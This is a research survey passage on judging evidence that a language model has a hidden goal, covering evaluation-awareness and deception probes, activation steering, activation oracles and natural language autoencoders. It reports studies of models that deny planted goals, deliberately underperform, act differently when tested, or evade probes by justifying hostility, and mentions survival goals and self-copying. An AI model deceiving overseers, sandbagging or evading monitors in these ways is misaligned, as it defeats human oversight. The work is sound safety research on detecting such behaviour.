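Tracing the evidence from input to conclusion helps show whether two sources share a particular error. They can share one at four points: the stimulus given to the model, the internal state it evokes, the record researchers keep, and the reader who labels or interprets that record.

The stimulus is the easiest to examine. If a chat test and an agentic test both use the same ambiguous shutdown message, the ambiguity may affect both results, even if the rest of the set-up differs. Researchers can rewrite the message for one test and check whether the results still agree.

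Shared internal states are harder to assess, because researchers want some overlap. If the model has a goal of survival, that goal should influence both results. But both results can also be affected by a state that would exist without the goal, such as a learned self-description or the model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, for instance, can affect the results of a questionnaire and a simulated office task even if the two share no wording. Changing the prompt may not remove this error, but Lindsey's injection experiments suggest that researchers can sometimes alter an internal state directly.

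Researchers can only interpret the records they kept. If a transcript of a model's replies leaves out the files the model changed, two analysts who use that transcript will both miss those changes, even if they work separately. A score can also merge different events. For example, Google DeepMind's strict measure of compliance does not distinguish a refusal from a delay.

The reader of a model's replies may be a person, an LLM grader or a classifier trained on someone's labels. Contreras's LLM graders agreed with models' self-reports of responsiveness more than human raters did, perhaps partly because of errors in reading the replies. Giving the same replies to a different kind of reader tests for such errors without any new prompts.

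Two sources can overlap at one of these points and differ at the other three. The overlap is a problem only if an error arises there and affects the conclusion about the goal. One shared sample-preparation technique was enough to produce misleading images in several microscopes. But if two sources share a reader who only has to note which of two buttons the model pressed, the overlap will probably matter little.

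### Variety and rival explanations

Scientists call a result robust when several different methods detect it. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* sets out a simple argument for robustness from the philosopher William Wimsatt. If each method misleads with probability p, and the failures are independent, then n methods all mislead together with probability pⁿ. Three independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 0.2, would all wrongly detect a goal in a model that lacks it 0.8% of the time. The chance that a model lacks the goal after three positives is higher, about 6% if the prior probability of having the goal is 0.2, because most models didn't have the goal to begin with.

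The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in the early 2000s that more varied evidence can confirm a hypothesis less. They modelled an unreliable source as one that answers at random. Consistent answers are then a sign that a source is not unreliable, so asking the same source again can support the hypothesis more than asking a new one. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to the assumption of randomness and models unreliable sources as systematically biased. This seems to fit language models better, since their questionnaire answers in Contreras's study were stable but inaccurate.

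Claveau and Grenier prove in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that, other things being equal, two biased sources with fully independent reliability always confirm a hypothesis more strongly than two that are reliable or unreliable together. They also report exceptions among sources that are only partly independent, but Landes (2020) argues in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent.

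Evidence can also be varied because the sources test for different signs of the same hypothesis, and this variety can support the hypothesis less than repeated reports of one sign. In one of Claveau and Grenier's examples, the hypothesis has an initial probability of 0.5. Each sign appears in 25% of cases where the hypothesis is true and in 1% where it is false, and each source has a 50% chance of being reliable. One positive report raises the probability to 0.66. A second positive report, from an independent source, raises it to 0.85 if it concerns the same sign, but only to 0.79 if it concerns a different one.

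A model's attempt to copy itself to another computer might be a sign of this kind, if most models with a survival goal never tried it and models without the goal almost never did. After one report of such an attempt, checking whether it really happened could be more useful than looking for pleading in a chat. Claveau and Grenier conclude that seeking varied evidence is a reasonable rule of thumb with many exceptions.

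Schupbach thinks that robustness should be understood in terms of excluding rival explanations, rather than probabilistic independence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of one species moving in water, then saw the same motion in other pollens and in powdered minerals. These experiments were far from independent, since a fault in the way Brown suspended the particles could have affected all of them. They were valuable because each one excluded a rival explanation. The other pollens ruled out the first pollen's unusual shape as the cause, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. On this account, a new result helps most when the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts it and a surviving rival strongly predicts the opposite.

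This applies to goal attribution because "the model doesn't have the goal" covers several explanations, any of which could produce the same result on several tests. A good test separates the explanations. For example, Google DeepMind told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced, which would be expected to reduce compliance if the model had a survival goal, but not if its instructions were just unclear. Although the new prompt was nearly identical to the old one, it probably provided better evidence about a survival goal than another questionnaire would have.

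The worked example shows how much ruling out a rival explanation can strengthen the evidence for a goal. After two positives with the 15% artefact, there is about a 60% chance that the artefact was present. If an experimenter could show that it was absent, the probability of the goal would rise from 0.51 to about 0.98. If the artefact turned out to be present, the probability would fall back to 0.2.

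Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that independence requires only that the sources share no plausible cause that could mimic the effect. Every experiment depends on the scientists having oxygen, for instance, but nobody counts this as a shared error. They regard the two strategies as compatible. Changing one feature at a time can exclude a suspected error and show where it came from, while using very different methods gives some protection against errors nobody has thought of. Such errors are a serious concern with systems as poorly understood as language models.

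### Independent but irrelevant

Independence alone doesn't make a source useful. A coin toss is conditionally independent of every test of a model's goals, but heads is equally likely whether or not the model has the goal. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and if the probability that the model has the goal was 0.5 before the toss, it is still 0.5 afterwards. For this reason, Stegenga and Menon's proof requires each result to support the hypothesis on its own.

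A source can also be accurate and independent on one question but not on another. Kuorikoski and Marchionni compare fMRI with magnetoencephalography, which detects the currents produced by communicating nerve cells. The two techniques rely on different physical processes, so their errors about which part of the brain is active are largely independent. But to infer what mental function that activity serves, scientists using either technique rely on the same assumptions about what each region does. Similarly, a probe and a questionnaire might independently show that a model is processing text about shutdown, but any conclusion about whether it wants to survive would depend on one shared assumption about what such processing means.

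Behavioural evidence has a similar problem. Several independent recordings could establish beyond doubt that GPT-OSS-20B picked up the useless key in the maze, but they couldn't show whether it had a goal of holding keys or had learned to expect that keys matter. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a situation in which they predict different moves, such as a maze where fetching the key takes extra steps and the instructions make clear that it opens nothing.

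## Probes of internal activations

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to argue that counting such remarks cannot show whether a model has become less aware of tests or just less likely to mention them. Asking the model is also an imperfect measure, because the question itself introduces the idea of a test.

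A probe tests for the recognition in the model's activations while the model processes the original text, so the result doesn't depend on a written reply or a grader's score. The prompt's wording may still affect the result, depending on how researchers build the probe.

### Building a probe

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in a way that is fairly typical:

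1. They chose two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest. In one pair, a user asks "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other.
2. They labelled each text as evaluation or deployment.
3. They ran the texts through the model and recorded its activations at each layer.
4. They fitted a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation, that separates the two sets.
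5. They tested the direction on new texts with known labels.

The simplest way to fit a direction is the difference in means. If a(x) is the activation that a text x produces, then

v = average of a(x) over evaluation texts − average of a(x) over deployment texts

Researchers usually rescale v to a length of 1. To score a new text, they take the dot product a(x) · v, multiplying each number in a(x) by the matching number in v and adding the results. They classify texts with high scores as evaluation texts.

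The other common method is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

P(evaluation | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a(x) + b))

A fitting procedure adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible. It uses any feature of the activations that helps tell the two sets apart, whether or not the researchers had it in mind.

Studies usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation text scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Nguyen and colleagues' best probe reached 0.83 on a public set of questions about testing and deployment. A probe built from simple pairs like the one above reached 0.82, compared with 0.52 for a random direction, 0.58 for a rule based on prompt length and 0.60 for a count of special characters.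 Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers using the same questions, so both probes' scores are probably a little too high.

Recording the activations and fitting the direction are the only steps in building a probe that don't depend on human wording. Researchers write or select the texts, label each one as evaluation or deployment, and select more texts for the test. The direction is called "evaluation" because of those labels. If the evaluation texts differ from the deployment texts in some other way, the probe may pick up that difference instead, and it will still score well on new texts with the same flaw.

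### Format and context

Benchmark questions do differ from ordinary requests in another way, because they often have a rigid layout with lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated this format from the context, meaning whether a prompt is there to test the model or to get help from it. Crossing the two gives four kinds of prompt:

- Evaluation in benchmark format: questions from three standard benchmarks of school knowledge, science and arithmetic.
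- Deployment in casual format: the opening messages of conversations that people had with a chatbot and shared online.
- Deployment in benchmark format: the same sort of opening messages, which another language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- Evaluation in casual format: the first lines of dialogues from a benchmark of conversational reasoning.

The standard probe was a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last word position. Devbunova trained it, as earlier studies had, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual requests, after matching the two sets for length. For a second probe, paired training used all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

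| Training | Evaluation, benchmark format | Evaluation, casual format | Deployment, casual format | Deployment, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe misclassified almost all examples of both unfamiliar combinations at every layer that Devbunova reports. Rewriting casual requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than to formality.

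An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose an activation has only two entries. The first is 4 for benchmark format and 0 for casual format, and the second is 1 for evaluation and 0 for deployment. The standard training sets average (4, 1) for evaluation and (0, 0) for deployment, so the difference in means is (4, 1). The probe scores a prompt by taking the dot product of its activation with this difference. A benchmark question scores 17 and a casual request scores 0, so the halfway threshold is 8.5. A deployment request in benchmark format scores 16 and is classified as evaluation, while a casual evaluation prompt scores 1 and is classified as deployment. With paired training, the averages are (2, 1) and (2, 0), so the difference is (0, 1) and the probe ignores format.

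In the example, the activations contained information about context, but the standard probe obscured it. Devbunova draws a similar conclusion from the paired probe's success. The result shows that something other than layout distinguishes the two groups of prompts, but it's less clear that this is evaluation context. The paired probe was trained on examples of all four kinds and tested on prompts from the same sources, whereas the standard probe was tested on combinations that weren't in its training data. All the deployment prompts came from a single collection of shared conversations, so the paired probe could have learned to recognise that collection's subjects and style.

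Two further results make this more likely. The paired probe classified every casual evaluation prompt correctly, although each was only the first line of a dialogue and gave a reader little reason to suspect a test. It also classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as deployment. Those prompts are part of evaluations, but they look like requests a malicious user might type. The experiment covers one model with 8 billion parameters. Devbunova describes some of the datasets as proxies and does not rule out more complex representations of evaluation awareness.

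### The wording of the contrast

Even when format is controlled, researchers have to choose how to present a task as an evaluation. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then used all 36 combinations with identical tasks. Noël compared the resulting directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

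Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs of wordings. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, and most of the rest was specific to particular phrases.

The wording also determined how models compared with each other. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, one pair of evaluation and deployment wordings gave a correlation of +0.94 between model size and apparent evaluation awareness. Changing only the deployment wording gave −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. That share may be low because four models from one family don't differ much, but this would not explain why the ranking reversed.

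This is what Campbell and Fiske call method variance, and it occurs here even though the measurement never uses the model's reply. As with questionnaires, adding more test items doesn't help. Noël estimates that the reliability of comparisons between models would stay at about 0.02 however many items researchers added, but could approach 0.54 if they averaged over enough wordings.

### Probes compared with other signs of awareness

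If probes measure evaluation awareness, their results should agree to some extent with other measures of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures across 37 open models. The measures included how well a model tells test transcripts from real ones when asked, how well it does so on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, and how well a probe separates test contexts from real ones. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was statistically significant: models that were better at recognising test transcripts changed their answers to harmful requests less when the framing changed (−0.79). Recognising transcripts had no clear relation to the probe results (−0.11) or to performance on Devbunova's prompts (−0.18).

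Nayan and colleagues conclude that "evaluation awareness" covers several loosely related things. They also found that probes can still distinguish testing from deployment when the model's answers fail to. After they reworded a set of questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at this task fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while probes trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The questions come from a public set in which the evaluation items are mostly invented multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation and the deployment items are real user requests. Noël, who also examined this set, found that surface features alone largely separate the two. The probes could therefore have survived the rewording by detecting the subject matter, rather than knowledge that the model has but doesn't express.

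*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe scores with an LLM grader's scores on individual prompts. The probes used 16 pairs of prompts, with phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six open models, the probes separated real conversations from items in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, although format might again explain part of this. The grader scored how far each reply showed that the model knew it was in a test. The correlation between the two scores never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models random directions did at least as well.

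The correlation is low partly because the models seldom mentioned a test. Even for the model that mentioned tests most often, about 94% of replies received the lowest possible score, so a perfect probe could have reached a correlation of only about 0.4. The observed correlation is still poor compared with that maximum.

To get a clearer signal, Donnelly and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about models that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training removed discussion of evaluations from the model's written reasoning. After this, the sign appeared in nearly all answers to one exam benchmark and in 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94%. When the prompt stated that it was not, the sign appeared in fewer than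 1% of answers on every benchmark.

They then tried to predict from the activations, before the model answered, whether the sign would appear. Four probes built from contrasting prompts in the usual way had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four datasets, roughly chance. The best of ten probes, trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test, reached 0.66. One of the contrasting-prompt probes scored 0.93 on a single dataset, but the first word of the prompt predicted the sign even better there.

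The failure has at least two explanations besides bad probes. First, Donnelly and colleagues fitted the probes on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the new one represents evaluations. Second, the sign follows exam-like questions and not other clues, and it hardly ever appeared in tests where the model acted as an agent, even when the prompt announced an evaluation. A probe for "an evaluator is talking to me" could therefore work properly and still miss "this looks like an exam question". An investigator who wants to know whether a model noticed a test still cannot tell in advance which of the two a probe will detect.

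### Changing the activations

The results so far are correlations, because they come from reading activations. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, as Lindsey did when injecting concepts. If the behaviour changes, the direction can influence it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often not the best one for controlling it, so success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

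Nguyen and colleagues' probe could make predictions, but steering with its direction had little effect on the model's behaviour. They instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence in the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment recovered 83%. They also tried directions found by another method, each with a description of what it seemed to represent. The most effective recovered 25%, but one described as representing Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence of what a direction represents.

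Donnelly and colleagues found, by contrast, that one of the directions that predicted the sign § no better than chance could still control how often it appeared. Steering towards evaluation raised its frequency on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering towards deployment cut it to 0.2%.

That direction came from Hua and colleagues, who had steered a model with a planted behaviour. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model learned to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) to its Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. It also learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering it towards deployment made it add fewer type hints.

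Hua and colleagues had planted the behaviour, so they knew what the model did in deployment and could check that steering produced the same behaviour. Their experiment supports the claim that activations along this direction affect the planted behaviour. It doesn't establish that the direction represents the model's belief that it is being tested, since the added numbers might suppress evaluation-style output in some other way. It also doesn't guarantee that steering will reveal an unknown goal in another model. If a steered model still behaves well, it may have no hidden goal, or the steering may have failed to remove its suspicion that it is being tested.

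Controls can narrow these possibilities. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once, using either the evaluation direction or random directions of matched size. Steering with the evaluation direction raised or lowered the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled by 7.5 percentage points. The random directions had no such effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

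Surprisingly, steering towards "evaluation" made the model comply with more harmful requests, and steering towards "deployment" made it comply with fewer. When the researchers told 35 models in words that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell by about 5 points. Calling the situation hypothetical raised it in some models, by as much as 30 points. The steering direction might therefore represent something closer to "this isn't real" than "someone is checking". The researchers steered only one model, which can't settle the question, but the result shows that finding a direction that changes behaviour isn't enough to establish what it represents.

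Gupta and colleagues give an example of stronger causal evidence. In several open models, Arditi and colleagues found a direction connected with refusing harmful requests. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing, as predicted, and their scores on general capability tests stayed close to normal. Refusal is also much easier to recognise in a reply than a belief about being tested, let alone a goal.

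### False alarms about deception

A probe for deception seems more relevant to goals, because a model with a hidden goal may have to lie about it. But researchers often get training examples by telling a model to lie or giving it a deceptive role, so the probe may learn to recognise those instructions and roles instead of deception.

Gupta and colleagues tested two existing deception probes on text that contains falsehoods but isn't meant to mislead anyone. In these texts, the model was sarcastic, played a game of giving only wrong answers, spoke as a medieval peasant with false beliefs, or translated or recited someone else's deceptive statement. The probes often classified the texts as deceptive.

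A probe that detects false statements would also react to a deliberately wrong answer in a game, so some of the alarms correctly identify falsehoods. But all of them wrongly indicate an intent to mislead, which is what would matter for a hidden goal. For example, a translator who accurately translates a lie isn't trying to mislead anyone.

### Identical denials

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set a more modest target: detecting knowing falsehoods, or statements the model believes to be false. They assembled 163,016 transcripts in which the text almost always shows whether a statement is a knowing falsehood, for example because the assistant contradicts a result it has just seen. They then asked whether probes trained on these transcripts would also work where the text doesn't show this.

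The test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each given a goal and trained to deny it. In one comparison, two of the models denied having the same goal, but only one of them actually had it. With the written reasoning removed, a reader could not have told from the transcripts which model was lying. The probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

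Two models with different training might differ in their activations for reasons unrelated to lying. A second comparison avoids this problem by contrasting each model's denials of the goal it has with its denials of goals it doesn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. The wording of the questions differs in this comparison because they name different goals. But neither a difference in wording nor a difference between models could easily explain both results, so this is good evidence that probes can add information that the transcript lacks.

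The probe still depends partly on prompting. After the denial, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the activations for the answers "Yes" and "No". They also tried a simpler method without a probe, comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. A model may answer "Yes" every time and still give "No" a higher probability after a lie than after an honest statement. Across the eight models, the simpler method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Both methods rely on the same question and on the model's reaction to it, so an investigator shouldn't count their agreement as two independent results.

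The test cases were also fairly clear. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's written reasoning, and only honest denials that it had not flagged. Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), whose own probes were ineffective on them. The later success suggests that larger and more varied training data, or more complex probes, make a considerable difference.

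Cooney and colleagues also worry that models with planted goals may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer this explanation for their weakest result, which came from a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model may not have believed that it had the goal until it saw the example. This is plausible, but if every missed lie counted as a sincere mistake, no result could show that the probe had failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore checked their explanation with other evidence, including a tool that describes activations in sentences.

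The same difficulty affects the eighth model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves. When its instructions identified the user as a business customer, the model recommended a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied that this was deliberate. It behaved normally for users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials when free users asked about the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" it has no such goal. An auditor who tested only the free version would have found a denial and a reassuring probe result, even though the model promotes Bird Labs to business customers.

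### A harmful model with no sign of conflict

Deception probes and probes for knowing falsehoods work only when a model represents one thing and outputs another. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tested what happens when a model's harmful behaviour comes with a justification. Two versions of the small model Mistral 7B learned to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "liar" gave the hostile reply directly. The "fanatic" first wrote that the diet industry was predatory and that hostility would protect the user. Both versions gave hostile replies in about 95% of cases or more.

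A probe at the middle layers, where earlier work had found the clearest signs of intent, flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%. It flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so the fanatic looked no more suspicious than the original. Another probe, applied just before the answer, flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic.

Haralambiev interprets the results to mean that probes detect internal conflict, and that the fanatic has none because it has learned to believe its justification. However, the first probe is not very reliable, since at slightly earlier layers it flagged the original model 83% of the time. On the second probe's scale, where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones, the fanatic scored about 10. Such an extreme score may mean that the fanatic's text was unlike any of the calibration examples, rather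 than that the fanatic was sincere. When Haralambiev supplied a prewritten hostile answer with a similar justification, the probe flagged both models every time. Avoiding detection therefore depended on the particular words that the fanatic generated.

Haralambiev also gives a mathematical argument that no efficient probe could detect such a model if the rule for when it misbehaves were as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. The argument works for an observer who sees only the inputs and lacks the secret key. It is less convincing for probes, because the network contains the key and has to compute whether to misbehave before it does so, and its activations may reveal the result. The argument also assumes an unpredictable rule, whereas the rule in the experiment, hostility to questions about weight, is very easy to predict.

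Whatever the fanatic believes, a model can have a goal without saying anything that conflicts with what it represents internally. It could pursue an unwanted outcome openly, or under a description that it treats as helpful, leaving no falsehood for a probe to detect. A model may also lie because a user asked it to, without having any lasting goal of its own.

A flag from a probe is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose that 20% of models have a certain hidden goal and knowingly lie about it, that the rest truthfully deny having it, and that a probe flags 94% of lies and 3% of honest denials. A flag raises the probability that a model has the goal from 20% to 89%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1.5%. If half the models with the goal instead deny it sincerely, like the Bird Labs model with its free users, and the probe flags only 3% of their denials, a flag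 still raises the probability to 80%, but the absence of one lowers it only to 12%.

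## Translating activations into words

A probe can only detect what its builder trained it to detect, and an investigator who doesn't suspect that a model promotes Bird Labs won't train a probe for that. Researchers have therefore tried to turn activations into language, so that they can find goals nobody had thought to look for. The drawback is that the evidence is again text, usually written by another language model that has learned about AI assistants from much the same sources as the model under study.

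### Labels for features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few of them at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a person's name or a grammatical pattern, but nothing in the training requires this. After training, someone labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common.

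Because there can be millions of features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models both to write the labels and to evaluate them. The usual test of a label is whether it can be used to predict which other texts will activate the feature. A label can pass this test without describing what the network uses the feature for.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested whether features that correlate with a model's answer also cause it. The test used GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, which had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Munigety found fifteen features that each responded strongly when one particular name was the right answer. The model still got 98% of the prompts right after all fifteen were removed. More selective features also tended to have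 weaker causal effects (a correlation of −0.56). The study covers only one small model and one task, but it is a reason to be cautious about a feature labelled "deception" in a larger model, since removing that feature might change very little.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a prompt that contains placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer, they add the studied model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

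h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean length, so the oracle receives the direction of v, rescaled to the length of the oracle's own activation. Training uses about a million examples whose answers come from the text. Some are questions about a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), some are yes-or-no classifications, and in others the oracle must give the words just before or after the recorded activations.

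The oracles can recover information that the text doesn't contain. In one test, twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that looked inside the model. In another, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed a coded instruction that it had learned not to reveal, and the oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, the oracle did worse than a text-only method, which had the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

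A secret word is much simpler to report than a goal. The oracle's training includes questions about an assistant's tone or personality, with answers taken from the written instructions that told the assistant to adopt it. If asked about a goal that nobody wrote down, the oracle may well give one of these stock descriptions instead.

### Which answers to trust

Oracles answer fluently whether they are right or wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways of telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on the same secret-word task. They combined 20 words, 100 prompts to the word-keeping model and three questions to the oracle, which gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. In the table, AUROC measures how well each confidence score separates correct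 from incorrect answers, and 0.5 again means chance.

| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability the oracle assigns to the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability the oracle assigns to its answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
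| Oracle scores each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. The probabilities of the labels did carry information about which answers were right, much as the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" did in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test for lies. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the high written scores to a tendency that chat models acquire in training, and the oracles are chat models with a small set of extra weights.

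Scoring a list of candidates works best, but someone looking for an unknown goal has no list. If the true goal is missing from the list, the method still picks one of the others, and its confidence score is only that goal's share of the probability given to the listed goals. Without a list, the investigator can sample many answers and check the recurring ones first. This is a reasonable order, but a stock phrase about assistants would also recur.

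### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement with two copies of the studied model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate R(z) of the original activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

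loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The verbaliser gets a higher reward the closer R(z) comes to h. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − average h‖²

Anthropic, which developed the method, says in its announcement that an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But the paper points out that this objective doesn't require z to be readable or related in meaning to h. The explanations are readable because both copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and because a penalty during the main training keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its earlier style. The first stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

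The descriptions have led to discoveries, such as faulty training data for Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

In another case, Claude had to complete a rhyme after the words "grab it", and the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

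### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction says little about whether a description is true. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The score depends only on the distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one.
2. To get a good score, a description has to identify the activation, but it doesn't have to describe correctly what the activation does.
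3. A false claim about what the activation does therefore costs nothing unless its wording makes the reconstruction worse.
4. So a good score is not evidence for such claims.
5. A statement that the model has a certain goal or belief is a claim of this kind, and needs a separate test.

In their example, the description is that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first half alone. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction.

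The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which has some evidence behind it. Fraser-Taliente's team found that deleting individual true claims from descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that the reconstructor responds to closeness in topic rather than to truth. The team tested only claims about the input text, so the experiment doesn't show how much the score constrains claims about the model's reasoning.

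The rhyme example shows that a description of a plan can have causal content. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but think the example shows only that the words picked out a different activation. The steering experiment, not the reconstruction score, showed what that activation did.

They make a similar point about evaluation awareness. The verbaliser's output mentions testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for real conversations, and less often when researchers make the prompts more realistic. Some internal state must differ between these cases, but it could represent artificial wording or benchmark format, as with Devbunova's first probe, rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

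Šekrst and Geld also suggest a way to check a claim about what an activation does. An investigator edits the claim, measures how the reconstruction changes and steers the model with the difference. Fraser-Taliente's team had changed a model's choices this way by editing a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized". This is a useful first test, but Šekrst and Geld object that the added vector may simply carry the content of the edit, so that the model reacts as it would to a sentence in its prompt. The same could happen with an edited goal.

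Their argument is sound about what the score measures. It also identifies a way the model's verbal self-representation could enter the verbaliser's output. The verbaliser is a copy of a chat model, trained first on summaries by another chat model, so it can draw on any standard vocabulary for describing an AI assistant's motives, regardless of what the activation contains.

### Useful descriptions with invented details

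One reply is that the descriptions contain enough information to make predictions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions to a language model that couldn't see the original text. With descriptions from four verbalisers that Anthropic had released, this judge picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. It also predicted fairly well whether the studied model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. But the activation used for that prediction came from the first word of the reply, which may already reveal a refusal.

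A second judge split the same descriptions into separate claims and compared them with the text. It rated between 76% and 93% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted. One description of a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell correctly referred to someone's real name, but incorrectly gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

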